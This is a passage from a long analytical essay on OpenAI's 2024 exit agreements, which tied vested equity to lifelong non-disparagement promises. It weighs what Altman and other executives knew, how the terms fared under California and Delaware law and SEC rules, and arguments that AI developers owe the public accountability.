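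Lightcap's signature was on the General Release, which set out the whole bargain. Anyone who read it through would have understood how OpenAI was using equity to keep people quiet. Yet Altman and Kwon made the apologies that drew attention, and most later argument has been about Altman.

Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses got into the holding-company agreement without Altman's knowledge, and received no direct answer. OpenAI also did not respond when Vox asked whether Altman's signature contradicted his public statement. If OpenAI had an innocent explanation, it had good reason to give it, but if it expected lawsuits, its lawyers might have advised it to stay quiet whether or not it had one.

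The documents also fitted together too well to be the result of a single mistake. The later threat to exclude one departing employee from future share sales is further evidence of this, because its author had presumably seen the first threat and looked for another. So some people at OpenAI must have understood what the terms did, even if the executives who signed them did not.

### What Altman told his staff

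According to Futurism, Altman also told an all-hands meeting that he had not known the clause existed. This was more specific than his public denial, "I did not know this was happening", which could mean that he had not known how hard his staff were pressing leavers to sign. A chief executive might easily be unaware of that. Vox published the documents with his signature immediately afterwards.

The account of the meeting comes from Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for Anthropic. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, opposing its plan to become an ordinary for-profit business, and Markov attached a three-page declaration. Fortune (2025) quoted him as calling Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit agreements and his part in them. Markov added that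 Altman was probably also lying to staff about other important things.

Markov was an employee at the time, so his declaration is good evidence of what Altman told staff but weaker evidence of what Altman knew. According to Futurism, Markov concluded that Altman had lied because Vox's documents, which anyone could read, contradicted Altman. Markov does not seem to have seen Altman discuss the clause before 2024. His new employer competes with OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution, though he signed a court filing and had little obvious to gain from it.

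The court refused the former employees permission to file the brief, saying that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions the court then had to decide. The court did not rule on whether Markov was right. Because of the refusal, OpenAI's lawyers never had to answer his declaration, and he never faced questions about it in connection with the brief.

### Altman's honesty on trial

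In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), people close to him had privately questioned whether they could trust him to lead OpenAI. The investigation drew on memos that Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others had compiled while they worked there, which Farrow and Marantz called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and Amodei had left OpenAI or were leaving when Vox broke the story of the exit terms, so their memos are unlikely to contain a reaction to it. The memos are only indirectly relevant, because Altman's denial deserves less benefit of the doubt if he has a long record of misleading colleagues. Even then, that record would not show that he had read clause 7.5(c).

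Musk's case against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, a few weeks later. Altman testified on 12 May and rejected other witnesses' claims that he was dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Tech Brew reported that the judge quickly stopped Musk's lawyer when he tried to bring up the New Yorker article during cross-examination. The lawyer also suggested that Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 by testifying that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman admitted to an indirect stake through an investment by Y Combinator.

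Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment were about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business, and neither depended on what Altman had known about the exit papers. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, so they did not decide whether his claims were sound. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to challenge the ruling, and Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested. Neither the verdict nor the cross-examination establishes whether Altman lied to his staff.

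### Knowledge, wilful blindness, negligence or honest oversight

The evidence might support any of four findings about what OpenAI's leaders knew, and the finding may differ among the executives who signed. People who say that the leaders "knew" or "didn't know" often overlook the possibilities in between.

Leaders would bear the most blame if they knew before the spring of 2024 that departing employees had to sign the agreement to keep equity they had earned. A leader who knew had chosen the arrangement or at least let it continue. If Altman knew, he also lied to his staff when he denied it. That would be a separate wrong, and might be the worse of the two for a company that asks the public to trust its account of dangerous technology. It would also make his apology, his one attempt to answer for the terms, dishonest.

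Wilful blindness means suspecting the truth and taking deliberate steps not to confirm it. An executive would be wilfully blind if he had heard that leavers were complaining about their equity, guessed why, and told his lawyers not to bother him with the details. Merely signing a contract without reading it is not enough. Courts often treat wilful blindness much like knowledge, because otherwise people could escape blame by arranging not to be told. None of the published documents shows Altman or Kwon turning away a warning, so this finding has the least direct support, although it is also the hardest to document from outside.

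If OpenAI's leaders signed papers that governed most of their employees' pay without finding out what happened to that pay when people left, they were negligent. The negligence would be serious, because millions of dollars per person were at stake and a single question to the company's lawyers would have been enough to check. The leaders also had more reason than most executives to be careful, since they were telling the public that their company could handle risks to all of humanity.

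OpenAI sent out the same threat for years and defended it when departing employees objected, so "honest oversight" is a poor description of the company's conduct. The term fits a chief executive who misses one clause in a long contract, a mistake that a reasonably careful person could also have made and that should be corrected but deserves little blame. Many readers probably took the apologies to be for an oversight of this kind.

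Altman wrote that he should have known about the clause, and Kwon wrote that the long delay was his fault. These are admissions of negligence, or something close to it, and the signatures support them. So even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, its leaders were at fault, and the remaining dispute is over whether they were also dishonest.

The evidence best supports a finding of negligence for Altman. There is a serious possibility that he knew about the clause, since his name was on the contract and OpenAI would not explain how the clause got there, but nobody has produced an email, minutes or a witness to show that he discussed it before 2024. Kwon is somewhat more likely to have known, because the letter he signed was short and blunt. His message to staff explained why the company had been slow to find the problem, but not how he had missed a sentence in that letter. The documents raise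 much the same suspicion about Lightcap and Yoon, and there is less public explanation to counter it.

OpenAI as a company can be to blame even if none of these four knew. People acting for it drafted the condition, enforced the seven-day deadline and wrote the later threat about future sales. Former employees are no better off if the chief executive never read the policy. Leaders who say they didn't know about a policy like this are also admitting that they had little control over how their company treated its critics.

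By OpenAI's own account, its team found the problem in mid-April 2024, about a month before Vox's first report. If so, people at the company knew for several weeks that former staff were keeping quiet under a threat that OpenAI says it never meant to carry out. Rewriting legal papers takes time, but the company could have emailed former staff at once to say that their equity was safe. It did not write to them until 23 May, six days after the story broke.

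OpenAI may also have kept sending the old papers during those weeks. Vox dated one of the emails refusing a departing employee more time only to "this spring", which could be before or after the team noticed the problem. The exit letters that OpenAI sent between mid-April and 17 May would show whether it was still using the old papers. If any still contained the condition, the company was making a threat that some of its own staff already knew was wrong.

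## The employees' view: earned pay was used to buy silence

Whether Altman had read clause 7.5(c) made little difference to the people deciding whether to sign. In the employees' view, OpenAI wronged them before anyone else, because it held on to money they had earned until they made a promise it had no right to demand. A restaurant would do much the same on a smaller scale if it kept a waiter's last wages until he promised never to criticise the food.

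Former employees object that OpenAI gave them nothing new in return for promising not to disparage the company, since it offered only equity they had already earned. They also say OpenAI got their agreement by threatening to take that equity away, which they would object to even if it had paid them well.

Recruits had agreed when they joined to sign a general release, which OpenAI could cite in its defense, but most learned only when they were leaving that it also wanted lifelong silence. By then they had done the work and could no longer negotiate the terms. Whether they would have won in court depends largely on which state's law applied. OpenAI dropped the terms before a court could decide.

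### Whether vested units were wages

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, California. Under section 206.5 of the California Labor Code, an employer may not require an employee to release a claim over wages that are due unless it has paid those wages. A release that breaks this rule is void, and the employer commits a misdemeanour. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a law firm's guide for employers, warns that holding back a bonus or deferred pay as leverage over a departing employee "can backfire in California".

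This rule helps former OpenAI employees only if their vested units were wages. The Supreme Court of California gave them a good argument for this in *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009), although the employee in that case lost. David Schachter, a stockbroker at a firm that later became part of Citigroup, chose to take 5% of his 1995 pay in company shares at a 25% discount. The shares would vest if he stayed for two years after receiving them. He resigned in March 1996 and lost all 82 shares, along with the pay he had used to buy them.

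The court accepted that the shares were wages even before they vested. But it held that employees earn incentive pay only when they meet its conditions, and Schachter had left before his shares vested. If he had stayed until then, he would have owned them without restriction. OpenAI's former employees were in a better position because they had worked for as long as the vesting schedule required.

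OpenAI could have pointed to another part of the same judgment, where the court said that the terms of an incentive plan, read under ordinary contract law, determine who qualifies for the pay. OpenAI's agreement required a signed release within 60 days, so a researcher with four years of service had arguably not finished earning her units by her last day.

The court's reason for allowing such conditions weakens that argument. Incentive pay is meant to encourage people to stay and work well. The court contrasted it with holiday pay, which employees earn day by day for past work and which California employers cannot cancel once it has vested. A person who has already resigned has no future service to encourage, so requiring her to keep quiet afterwards does little to serve the purpose of incentive pay. But the judges expressly limited the holiday-pay rule to holiday pay, and an arbitrator might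 have preferred to apply OpenAI's contract as written.

The answer would have decided which rule applied:

| How an arbitrator might have classed vested units | Consequence under California law |
|---|---|
| Wages due but not yet paid | OpenAI could not require a release of wage claims before handing them over (section 206.5) |
| Wages already paid | OpenAI could not take them back (section 221) |
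| Pay not yet earned, because the leaver had not signed | OpenAI could withhold them under the contract |

OpenAI's case therefore depended on the last reading. Arguing that the units already belonged to the employee would not have helped, because an employer may not take wages back from its staff. A departing employee who had offered her own plain release would have had a further argument, because the court also noted that one party to a contract may not stop the other from completing it.

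California lets employers settle genuine disputes about pay. In the California Court of Appeal's *Chindarah v. Pick Up Stix, Inc* (2009), the company and its staff disagreed in good faith over whether it had classified them correctly, and so whether it owed them more pay. The trial court upheld the releases that staff had signed. OpenAI would have had more difficulty claiming such a dispute, because its own release described the units as vested. It would have had to say that the dispute was over the signing condition itself.

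Even a former employee who clearly won under section 206.5 might not have been free to speak. The section makes the release void but has no provision on promises of silence, and OpenAI had put both in one document. An arbitrator might have struck out the whole document or only the part about wages.

### Five business days, and a missing sentence

California also regulates how employers present separation agreements. Section 12964.5 of the state's Government Code requires an employer to tell a departing employee that she has a right to consult a lawyer and to give her a reasonable time to do so, "not less than five business days". She may sign sooner, but the employer may not pressure her to do so by threatening to withdraw or change the offer before that time is up.

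The law requires a reasonable time, with a minimum of five business days. OpenAI's one-week deadline seems to have met that minimum exactly, except in a week with a public holiday. The representative who told a departing employee that the company was "doing things by the book" may therefore have been right about the deadline. But a week was hardly a reasonable time for the two departing employees who asked for more.

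The same section restricts what a non-disparagement clause may cover. Lawmakers first applied these limits to people getting or keeping a job. According to *SB 331 (Leyva)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill that became law in 2021, the bill extended them to severance agreements, with support from worker and civil rights groups and opposition from employers' associations. A clause that limits what a departing employee can disclose about workplace conditions must now state, in substance, that she may still discuss conduct she has reason to believe is unlawful.

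The exceptions in OpenAI's clause 14 covered legal duties and labour rights that an employee cannot sign away, which falls short of the required wording. Unless OpenAI supplied that wording elsewhere in its documents, the clause broke the rule, and OpenAI could not have enforced it against someone who reported harassment or fraud. But the rule protects only information about unlawful acts, so it would not have protected a researcher who thought OpenAI had tested a model too hastily without breaking any law.

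### Delaware's respect for harsh bargains

OpenAI would have had a better chance under Delaware law. Many American companies are organised in Delaware, and its courts are reluctant to rewrite business contracts. In *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court considered six former partners of a financial firm who had resigned in 2010 and 2011 and joined competitors. The partnership agreement let the firm withhold payments due over the four years after a partner left if that partner competed with it. Each of the six lost between just under $100,000 and more than $5 million.

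A lower court, the Court of Chancery, had ordered the firm to pay. In its opinion, the judge noted that the partners had signed a standard form with no chance to negotiate, and that each partner's loss depended on what they had earned and contributed, regardless of the harm to the firm. Her objection fits OpenAI well, since one former employee could have lost $50,000 and another $5 million for making the same critical remark to a newspaper, although it did the company the same damage.

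The Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2024, four months before Vox's first report. It said courts should hold sophisticated parties to such agreements "absent unconscionability, bad faith, or other extraordinary circumstances". Unconscionable terms are, roughly, those so unfair that no court should enforce them. The judges reasoned that a partner who loses money for competing can still compete, unlike one under a court order not to. They also noted that the six, while still at the firm, had benefited when other partners forfeited payments. Cantor's internal documents suggested that it used the condition to avoid paying about 40% of former partners.

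Two details of the case are closer to OpenAI's terms than the competition ruling is. Cantor's agreement also barred former partners from taking part in disparaging comments to the media, and they could lose the same payments if they did. The Supreme Court decided the appeal on competition alone and did not decide whether a firm may take someone's money for criticising it. Brad Ainslie, one of the six, had also refused to sign a release of his claims against the firm, and Cantor withheld his basic payout as well. The Court of Chancery judge, who had little liking for forfeitures and sided with Ainslie on competition, still allowed this, and he did not appeal that part.

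Cantor Fitzgerald was a limited partnership, and by statute, courts must give the greatest possible effect to such partnerships' agreements. A matching Delaware rule lets limited liability companies, such as OpenAI's holding company, include penalties and forfeitures in theirs. In December 2024, the court extended its approach beyond partnerships in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (Seitz, 2024). Rutledge, a plant manager at a car-parts company, was earning $109,000 a year when he left for a competitor, and the company sought to recover the proceeds of shares he had received over eight years. Chief Justice Seitz, writing for the court, advised a federal appeals court that its approach covers stock agreements like Rutledge's and money the employee has already received.

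Employees have some counterarguments even under Delaware law. The court enforces these bargains because the person made an informed choice, but OpenAI's recruits did not know they would have to promise silence. The court in Rutledge's case also left open whether a clawback might be so extreme in length and hardship that it left an unsophisticated employee no real choice. Cantor's condition lasted four years and Rutledge's nine months, while the promise OpenAI required lasted for life. But a court might well treat a researcher with millions in equity as sophisticated.

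The Delaware judges listed California among the states that look more strictly at clauses making people forfeit pay for competing. The California arguments look stronger for an employee who lived and worked in San Francisco, since the dispute was about pay for work done there. But neither side could have been sure of winning. Because OpenAI's documents sent disputes to a private arbitrator, one former employee's win might have done little to help the next.

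### Federal labour law and the Securities and Exchange Commission

The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, ruled in 2023 against McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital. It held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement whose broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms make employees give up their labour rights. The ruling was in force when departing OpenAI employees received their exit papers in spring 2024. However, it excludes supervisors, and it protects talk about pay and working conditions much more clearly than criticism of a company's technology.

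Two later developments have somewhat weakened the ruling. In September 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital without endorsing the Board's broader change in the law. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on how employers should apply the ruling. Neither step overturned the ruling, which only the Board or a court can do.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that a particular person stayed silent, so a restrictive clause can break the rule even if the employer never enforces it. OpenAI's defence that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity would have been much less useful under this rule than it was in public.

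The rule applies to any "person", which includes a private company. Securities law also covers private sales, and OpenAI had sold stakes to investors and arranged for staff to sell theirs. Luskin (2024) wrote in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* that the rules reach privately held limited liability companies. She worked for the law firm that represented the whistleblowers, but the SEC had already enforced the rule against a privately held energy company, Monolith Resources, which agreed in 2023 to pay $225,000 over separation agreements that made employees give up whistleblower awards.

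The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July 2024. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto summarised four alleged violations in OpenAI's agreements:

- **No exemption for the SEC.** The non-disparagement clauses did not exempt reports of securities violations to the regulator.
- **Prior consent.** Employees needed the company's permission before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
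- **Secret agreements.** Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- **Waived awards.** Employees gave up payments that Congress had created to encourage and support whistleblowers.

The General Release that Vox published gives mixed support to the first of these allegations. Clause 5 let people file charges with a government agency and give it information, which left some room for reporting to the SEC. But a former employee would have had to work out that this permission overrode her promise not to disparage OpenAI, and would have risked her equity if she was wrong. The complaint also covered other agreements, which may not have included this permission.

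Requiring employees to get OpenAI's consent before reporting would have done more to stop reports than any other term on the list. An employee who must ask her employer before going to a regulator has to reveal both her suspicion and her name. The whistleblowers in this case could not have stayed anonymous if they had first asked OpenAI for permission. The agreements were also secret. Clause 10 let a person show a term to her own lawyer to ask whether it was lawful, but it did not list regulators among the people she could tell.

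The published release most clearly supports the allegation about awards, because clause 5 said employees gave up any money that resulted from a report. When the SEC collects more than $1 million through a case, it can pay the person who reported the wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the money. On a $10 million penalty, that is $1 million to $3 million, about as much as many departing OpenAI employees stood to lose in equity. The release therefore removed a reward that might have offset the fear of losing equity.

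Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, require the company to tell past and current staff about their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement. According to Luskin, the lawyers also wanted fines for companies that had already corrected their terms. That mattered because OpenAI had released most former staff from the non-disparagement promise in May. If companies can avoid fines by correcting a clause after a journalist exposes it, they have little reason to check their contracts earlier.

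Rule 21F-17 only partly supports the employees' view. It protects reports of securities law violations, so a researcher worried about rushed safety tests would have had to show, for example, that OpenAI had misled investors about them. Later AI whistleblower laws partly address this gap. The rule also covers only communication with the SEC, so it would not have protected someone who wanted to warn the public.

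### Grassley's three questions

Senator Grassley, whose office had received the letter from whistleblowers, said in a written statement that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on their right to speak up and be paid for protected disclosures, ABC News reported. His staff spoke to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July 2024 and asked for records. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman and asked for answers by 15 August to three questions:

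1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
2. How many requests had employees made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had OpenAI allowed each disclosure?
3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and how had each one ended?

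The second question tested the allegation about prior consent. If OpenAI had received even one request, its staff evidently believed they needed permission. A reply of "none" would have been harder to interpret, since it could mean that nobody wanted to report anything or that nobody dared to ask.

Grassley was then the senior member of the minority party on the Senate's budget committee, so he could not compel OpenAI to reply. The SEC does not normally announce investigations it closes without bringing a case, and Kohn's firm said the details of the complaint had to stay confidential. The public and the former employees whose agreements were at issue may therefore never learn what the SEC concluded, although the employees could have learned from a finding in their favour which promises had never bound them.

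### If the price had been fair

The employees' view clearly explains what OpenAI did wrong, but the explanation depends on how the company obtained the promise not to criticise it. Suppose instead that OpenAI let all departing employees keep their vested units, whether or not they signed. It then offers a departing safety researcher $500,000 for a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. It gives her a month to decide, pays for a lawyer to advise her, and leaves her free to report anything to any regulator. She has no complaints about OpenAI that she wants to make, so she gladly takes the money.

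On the employees' view, nothing is wrong if a departing employee freely accepts payment for a promise not to criticize OpenAI. But two years later she may learn something from her old work that bears on whether OpenAI's models are safe, and she will have sold her right to say so in public. People outside the company would hear no more from her than if OpenAI had threatened her vested equity. They might hear less from her colleagues, because a generous offer could persuade people to sign who would have refused out of anger at a threat.

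Under this view, employees were also wronged in proportion to the equity they held. An engineer with $5 million in units and nothing critical to say would be more seriously wronged than a junior tester with $50,000 who had seen a dangerous fault. That is a reasonable way to work out who is owed money. But people who wanted to know whether OpenAI was competing responsibly would have lost much more from the tester's silence, and giving back her $50,000 would not have told them what she had seen.

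## The public-duty view: silencing insiders breaks the duty to answer for the race

On the public-duty view, the junior tester's case is among the worst, because people outside OpenAI never heard her warning about a dangerous fault. The $500,000 offer is also wrong on this view, though it is acceptable on the employees' view.

The argument has five steps:

1. Leaders who impose a risk on everyone, and say they have no choice, owe an account of why they have no choice.
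2. Their case rests partly on facts that outsiders cannot see, such as how far rivals have got, how wide the company's safety margins are and what it has given up for speed.
3. An account counts only if somebody able to contradict it is free to do so.
4. Insiders are able to contradict it.
5. A company that penalises insiders for contradicting its leaders disables this check, so its leaders fail in their duty to account.

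### Why a plea of necessity calls for an account

OpenAI's leaders can hardly deny that the risk falls on everyone. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman was one of over 300 people who signed a May 2023 statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that read, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority".

Plenty of businesses, such as haulage firms, put strangers at risk without owing each of them an explanation. Most people think a haulage firm does enough if it obeys traffic law and carries insurance. Legislators have already debated how much danger from lorries people should tolerate, and if a lorry kills a pedestrian, a court can make the firm pay the victim's family. In 2023, by contrast, few laws dealt with the risk that Altman had described, and nobody could pay compensation for extinction.

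The haulage firm also does not claim that it has no choice. A developer who says that somebody else will build the technology anyway is asking people to drop an objection they would otherwise be entitled to press. His claim may be false, so they can reasonably ask for his evidence.

Governments have long made similar pleas. In *Necessary but Illegitimate* (2022), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska discusses the British government's refusal to release the Cabinet minutes on the Iraq war and the Polish government's refusal to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons in Poland. Both governments pleaded necessity. The British government said ministers needed privacy to challenge each other, and the Polish government cited national security.

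Mokrosinska argues that this kind of plea is very hard to contain. If officials accept that they owe the public openness until a danger reaches a certain size, they judge the size themselves, and each danger they had not foreseen gives them a reason to lower the threshold. The British government blocked the minutes with a veto meant for exceptional cases. The Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, warned that requests for such minutes would "by definition" always be vetoed.

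A developer in a race can lower its safety standards in the same way. If a rival's launch justifies shorter safety tests this year, the next launch may justify even shorter ones. OpenAI had set one limit in advance, the Charter's promise to assist a careful rival that came close to AGI, but only OpenAI decided whether a rival had come close enough.

Mokrosinska concludes that necessity alone never gives a democratic government the authority to act in secret. But necessity may still leave room for what the philosopher David Owen calls vindication, when people look back on a wrongful act and, all things considered, have no reason to regret it. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), she asks whether the public should judge emergency actions this way afterwards.

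Vindication by results is probably the most generous standard leaders in a race could hope for, since it lets them act now and answer for the results later. But people can hardly judge the results fairly if those who saw the decisions have promised never to criticise them. The Information Commissioner complained that the most significant Cabinet minutes might stay secret for 30 years, but the promise OpenAI asked for had no end date.

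### Whether executives owe the public what officials owe it

Altman was not elected, and Mokrosinska writes about states. Mark Bovens also had public bodies in mind in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who gives an account, and a forum, which questions and judges it. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a single journalist.

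Bovens does not count propaganda or general announcements as giving an account. By that standard, OpenAI's essays on superintelligence did not give one, because readers could not insist on an answer. Altman's interviews came closer, but a journalist can press him only if she knows enough to see what he has left out.

There is a strong case that executives owe the public much less than officials do. Voters pass power to representatives, who pass it to ministers and civil servants, and each answers to whoever gave them power. OpenAI got its money from investors and customers, who can take it elsewhere. It also owns its records, while a government keeps records on its citizens' behalf. Citizens who dislike what a company does can elect legislators to regulate it, and the company then answers to the regulator.

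If a company owed its account to everybody, it would also be hard to say who the forum was. Bovens accepts that accountability to the public or to civil groups, which he calls social accountability, usually rests on a moral obligation. Such groups often have no power to judge or impose consequences.

The public-duty view begins with the reasons for wanting accountability. Bovens gives three, and only one, democratic control of officials, depends on voters having handed over power. The other two are that accountability restrains people who might abuse their position and that criticism helps organisations to learn. Both apply to a company that expects to build machines more capable than people.

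Sissela Bok makes a related argument in *Secrets* (1982). She gives people considerable control over their own secrets, but thinks that those who hold power over others have a much weaker claim to secrecy. OpenAI's power over outsiders was unusual in that they could not escape it by avoiding the company's products. A customer who distrusts ChatGPT can cancel her subscription and still suffer the consequences if somebody loses control of a superintelligent system.

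OpenAI had also volunteered for a higher standard by writing that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity and calling for great scrutiny of every attempt to build AGI. Its leaders justified racing by arguing that no single developer should have sole control of AGI, which is the sort of aim a government has on behalf of its citizens. A company that appeals to such an aim cannot easily claim to be only a private business when citizens ask how the work is going.

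Much of this disagreement disappears once the duty is made more specific. The exit terms broke a duty not to punish former staff who say that the company's public account is wrong. That duty does not depend on the company's leaders having been elected. Publishing internal safety records would be a much heavier duty for a private company, and most people would want a legislature to impose it.

OpenAI could fail at accountability even though the public had almost no mechanism for calling it to account. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which a forum can call somebody to account, from accountability as a virtue, a standard of good conduct. OpenAI failed mainly in the second sense. The failure was not minor, because when nobody can compel leaders to answer, people depend almost entirely on the leaders' willingness to hear criticism.

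### What outsiders could not check

Outsiders can dispute OpenAI's claim that others will build powerful AI in any case, but they have far less information for judging its claim that it would be more careful than the others. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* states that AI companies hold a lot of non-public information about what their systems can do, how adequate their protective measures are and how likely various harms are. For example, if a safety team had asked for six weeks of testing and got one week, only people inside the company would have known.

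Rivals' progress is a weaker example, because OpenAI's staff cannot see inside Google and may know little more about its progress than a well-read outsider. But they know what their managers believed about rivals at the time, which is valuable evidence when the managers later cite a rival's progress as their reason for hurrying.

Secrecy can hide value judgements as well as facts. Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency showed that officials had decided for the public how much privacy to give up for security. Mokrosinska notes that reasonable citizens disagree about this trade-off and that secrecy had kept them from debating it. People could disagree at least as much about what chance of disaster is worth accepting to stop a careless rival from getting ahead.

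### Why somebody must be free to contradict

If people hear only from the company, they can't tell an honest account from a skilful false one. The political theorist Rahul Sagar similarly argues in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that voters cannot use an election to control a government if they and its rivals lack the information to judge its performance.

But investors trust company accounts without asking whether a former bookkeeper disagrees, because an outside auditor has checked the figures and could have refused to approve them. This suggests that the third step should instead require that some informed person outside the leaders' control be free to contradict them. That person need not be an insider, but in 2024 no American law required an independent audit of an AI developer's safety claims, so insiders were often the only candidates.

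A company could also let employees contradict its public statements without releasing internal documents. A commenter on the aysja post about OpenAI's agreements recalled a proposal by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, that laboratories mark certain public statements as open to challenge. Employees could then anonymously add caveats or contradictions, which the laboratory would display beside the statement. Readers would learn that an employee disagreed, though they might struggle to tell a serious objection from a grudge.

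The political theorist Dennis Thompson offers a more moderate test for governments. He accepts that officials could not carry out some policies if they had to announce them first. He and Amy Gutmann argue that such secrecy can be legitimate if citizens have been able to debate whether it is necessary. Officials may withhold the details, but they must admit that they are doing so and explain why. Thompson called this "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". Mokrosinska, who quotes the phrase, thinks this approach still gives necessity more authority than it can have. Thompson acknowledged that people may learn too little this way to give valid approval.

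This is the most useful test for a company with real secrets, because the company can pass it without revealing any of them. OpenAI could have announced that it asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and explained why. Researchers could then have weighed this before joining, and legislators could have objected. OpenAI made no such announcement, and clause 10 of its release prohibited departing employees from telling the public themselves.

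Insiders can also help outsiders find out who was responsible for what, which is hard in a large organisation because decisions pass through so many committees and desks. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A former employee can often say who asked for a delay and who refused it. But how much of an organisation's account insiders can dispute depends on how it divides its work. Many people on the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, didn't know what they were making, so they could not have disputed the government's reasons for making it.

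### How a threat weakens the check

Insiders are not usually the forum themselves, but they can tell a newspaper or a Senate committee what to ask about. A threat against them can therefore disrupt the process before anyone has questioned the company's leaders. It can also punish the wrong person. An actor who gives a bad account should face the consequences, but under clause 11 of OpenAI's release, a former employee who criticised that account could lose her equity.

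A non-disparagement promise distorts what the public hears because it restricts only criticism, whereas a duty of confidentiality covers good and bad news alike. Under OpenAI's clause 14, a former researcher who thought the company was handling the race well could have said so on television, while one who thought the opposite had to keep quiet or risk losing her vested equity. Viewers would have seen a fairly positive consensus among former staff, even if those staff were evenly divided.

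Saying that all this disabled the check is an exaggeration, because Clause 5 let people give information to government agencies and somebody leaked the exit papers to Vox. It is hard to establish how many people the terms actually silenced. But the argument still works if the terms only weakened the check, because a company can partly fail in its duty.

### The open letter of June 2024

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies argued much of this case themselves on 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI told former staff that they would keep their vested units. Seven gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic.

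The other six signed anonymously. Four were current OpenAI employees and two were former ones. The two former employees withheld their names even though the company had already dropped its threat to vested equity, which suggests that equity was not their only worry, though they might have had reasons unconnected with OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter.

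The signatories began with risks that AI companies had acknowledged, from deeper inequality to a loss of control that might end in human extinction. They wrote that these companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. They may well have been thinking of OpenAI's nonprofit board. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

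They concluded that, until governments oversee AI companies effectively, the public must rely largely on current and former employees to hold the companies to account. Confidentiality agreements prevented these employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Whistleblower laws gave them little help because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

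The signatories asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company should not make or enforce any agreement against criticising it over risks, or retaliate by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It should provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take such concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It should support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise these concerns in public as well, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
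4. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first request would have covered exclusion from tender offers as well as cancellation of units, because a company that bars someone from selling their units certainly hinders the benefit. But it would have protected only criticism about risk. A company could still have enforced a promise not to criticise its pay, its products or its chief executive's manners. People would have argued over cases in between, such as an accusation that he had misled the board.

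The fourth request is the most contentious, since it would sometimes protect people who broke a promise of confidentiality. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid unnecessary disclosures and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. They wrote that staff should stay free to go to the public until such a process existed, but did not say who would decide whether it was adequate. The company would probably approve a process too early, and an angry employee might never accept one.

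The letter doesn't mention race reasoning, so its argument is broader than the five-step one. It would apply to any AI company that created serious risks and held most of the information about them, even one that never claimed to have been forced into anything. OpenAI's claim that it had acted out of necessity gave it an additional reason to answer for its actions.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. Staff who used either channel would have been reporting to the company they were worried about. A researcher concerned about Altman's decisions would have had particular reason to doubt a committee he sat on.

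Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman that OpenAI seemed to be putting commercial success ahead of transparency and safety, citing the signatories' letter and the exit terms. They attributed to the signatories the phrase "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", which is not in that letter, and described the exit terms in words from Vox's first report. Their questions relied on what former employees and a journalist had managed to make public.

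### The OpenAI Files

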